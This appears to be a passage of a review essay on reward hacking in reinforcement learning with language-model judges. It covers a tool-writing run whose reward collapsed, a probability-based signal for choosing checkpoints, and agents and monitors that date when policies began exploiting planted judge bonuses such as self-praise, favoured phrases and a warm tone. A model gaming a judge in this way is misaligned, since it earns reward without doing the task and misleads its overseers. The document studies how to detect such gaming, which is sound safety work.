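| Step | Reward for writing tools | E | J | Failed first check | Function missing | Parameters mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.363 | 0.386 | 0.460 | 34.9% | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 1.809 | 0.466 | 0.614 | 10.4% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 0.670 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
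| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 0.710 | 9.4% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 0.722 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 0.453 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Training seemed to be going well until step 5, and then the reward fell by 23% in one step. Tam and colleagues went through the records of individual attempts and found that 5 of 197 tools (2.5%) failed the first check at step 5 and 46 of 238 (19.3%) failed it at step 6. They do not explain why the 19.3% is lower than the 23.9% in the running log. In 26 of the 46 failures the function was missing, and in the other 20 the parameters did not match. In one case the schema named a function `find_lcm`, but the code had no main function with that name.

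The separate figures helped identify the fault. After step 5, Tam and colleagues replaced the model that answered the test questions with a newer copy of the policy, so a developer who saw only the fall in E might have blamed the replacement. But tools that passed the first check still led to 5.26 correct answers out of 8 at step 6, compared with 5.44 at step 5. If the failure rate on the first check had stayed at 2.6%, E would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.50, so failed first checks explain about 87% of the drop.

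They explain less of what happened next. At step 7, tools that passed the first check led to correct answers on about 46% of the test questions, down from 66% at step 6. The tools, or the model that used them, must also have become worse by then.

Tam and colleagues say that the total reward had looked healthy and that only the separate violation rates gave warning of the failure. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. At step 5 the violation rates looked healthy too, with no missing functions, and at step 6 they worsened together with the total. Tam and colleagues suggest an alarm for when more than 10% of tools fail the first check. That alarm would have gone off at steps 1 and 2, when the policy was still learning the format, and again at step 6, when an alarm on the total reward would have gone off too. The separate rates showed the developers what had gone wrong,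 but they did not reveal the failure any earlier than the total did.

### Did the judge's partial credit cause the collapse?

Tam and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the program's rule and the judge's. Suppose the named function is missing, so F and E are both 0, but the judge still gives the tool 0.4 after halving its score. The tool then earns

0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

They call this a "gradient leak", because a positive reward for broken code could lead training to reinforce it.

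For that to happen, the broken tool would have to score higher than the average attempt at the same prompt. The mean reward at step 5 was 2.12, so a tool that scored 0.2 would normally be far below average. In their main runs, Tam and colleagues sampled eight attempts per prompt. If one of the eight scored 2.12 and the other seven scored 0.2, the mean would be 0.44 and training would still make the broken tools less likely. The leak could matter only for prompts on which nearly every attempt failed.

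A more basic problem is that Tam and colleagues also say a failed first check ended the attempt before the judge scored it, in which case a broken tool could not have earned the 0.2. The logged scores fit this account. If failed attempts count as zero in the average for J, the tools that the judge did score averaged about 0.74 at both step 5 and step 6, and the curve for J fell because fewer tools reached the judge.

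The judge may still have contributed indirectly. Its instructions favoured code divided into well-named functions, and such code had also done well on the test questions. Tam and colleagues think that the policy learned to write more and more helper functions until the name in the schema no longer matched any of them. This is plausible, but they don't describe a run in which they changed only the judge's rule. Ordinary instability early in training could also have caused the collapse.

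Their design advice is sensible whatever the cause was. They changed the judge's rule so that a missing function now gets zero, while smaller mismatches still halve the score. They also told the judge to look for the named function first, and added scored examples of tools that break this rule. They recommend checking structural requirements with a program wherever possible, and counting the judge's score only when the program's check has passed. They would also chart each kind of violation separately and set alarms on those charts as well as on the total.

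### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The log exposed the fault in the SMITH run because a program could detect that a function was missing. But a judge's mistaken approvals look the same in the log as its correct ones. To find them, a developer needs a measure that does not depend on the training judge. A reference panel is one, but it requires calls to several expensive models at every checkpoint.

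Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it cannot. At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 test prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then computes how probable each of these answers is with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

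average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The result is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is less likely without it. Suppose the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric. If training brings the gap to −0.1, the figure rises to 90%. The policy has then come closer to writing the answers it would give with the rubric, even when it can't see it.

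In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the reference panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly almost regardless of what they measure, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. With gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked in the middle of training, while the judge's own reward was highest at or near the end and so gave no indication that training should stop earlier.

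A developer could therefore save regular checkpoints and keep the one whose gap is closest to zero. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical runs with policies of three sizes, all trained with gpt-4o-mini as judge.

| Policy size | Peak of the gap | Peak of the panel's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | step 325 | step 400 |

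Choosing the checkpoint by the gap gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing the one with the highest training reward gave a panel reward between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best, so even stopping late lowered panel reward only slightly in these runs.

The measure would be useless if the answers written with the rubric in view became worse during training, because the gap could then close without the policy's ordinary answers improving. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with gpt-4o-mini. The panel's score for the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above its score for the policy's ordinary answers at every checkpoint. Answers grew most in the runs with the weaker judge, where the gap stopped closing, so longer answers do not explain the results either.

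A serious limitation of the gap, however, is that it only measures progress towards the rubric's criteria. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet judges without access to the rubric preferred the original model's shorter and more accurate answers. The gap did not reflect this because the rubric gave brevity and accuracy little weight. The gap is also a single number for the whole policy, so it cannot show which criterion the judge is wrongly crediting.

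### Finding the shift from answers and total scores

An observer may not need to see the reward's separate terms to notice that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues studied this with CHERRL, their environment that adds a bonus for one known pattern to a judge's score. Using the six runs in which the policy had exploited the bonus, they tested whether several detectors could find the step at which the exploitation began. The detectors could see prompts, answers and rubrics, but not the clean score or the bonus. All except one type of monitor could also see the total score.

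Wang and colleagues built a detection agent for this purpose, a language model that can read the logs, compute statistics and run Python code. In its successful searches, it first compared answers from early and late in training to find a habit that had become more common. It then measured how often the habit appeared at various training steps to narrow down when it took hold.

They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor could read the policy's reasoning as well as its answers, but it assessed each step separately and had no tools. All three detectors in the table used the language model Qwen3.5-plus.

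| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, strict layout | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |

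The detection agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Its largest error was on the strict layout, which spread so gradually that Wang and colleagues' own thresholds put the onset anywhere between steps 301 and 443. The fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, and a version that could see the total scores also missed three. A friendly closing line looks normal in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when an observer notices that more and more answers end that way.

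Claude Code also found exploitation in every run, both with this model and with three of Anthropic's. Being free to compare stages of training therefore seems to have mattered more for noticing the exploitation than the agent's special design, which mainly helped date it more accurately. An investigation by the detection agent cost about five cents, compared with a third of a cent for the fixed monitor.

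The detection agent was less reliable at identifying what the policy was exploiting. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it reported that answers were getting longer, even though its evidence included "feel free", the phrase the bonus rewarded. In the run with a warm tone, it reported that the policy was padding its answers with remarks about the answers themselves. A separate curve for the bonus would have shown the exploit immediately.

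The test was also easier than a real investigation. Every run contained exploitation, so the results give no false alarm rate. The detectors examined complete logs after training had ended, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the exploitation in time to stop a run. The planted patterns were fairly conspicuous, whereas the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as those for meeting only part of a criterion, would probably be much harder to spot by looking for a habit that spreads.

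No published experiment seems to compare how well people or programs detect reward hacking with and without a log of each term. CHERRL recorded the clean score and the bonus separately, and Wang and colleagues used both records to date the onsets but withheld them from every detector. The evidence for separate logs therefore comes mainly from cases like the SMITH run, in which the failure rate of an exact check showed where to look. The methods that successfully detected false credit all used information that the training judge had not supplied, whether a stronger judge's verdicts, the policy's own probabilities or a comparison of answers over time.
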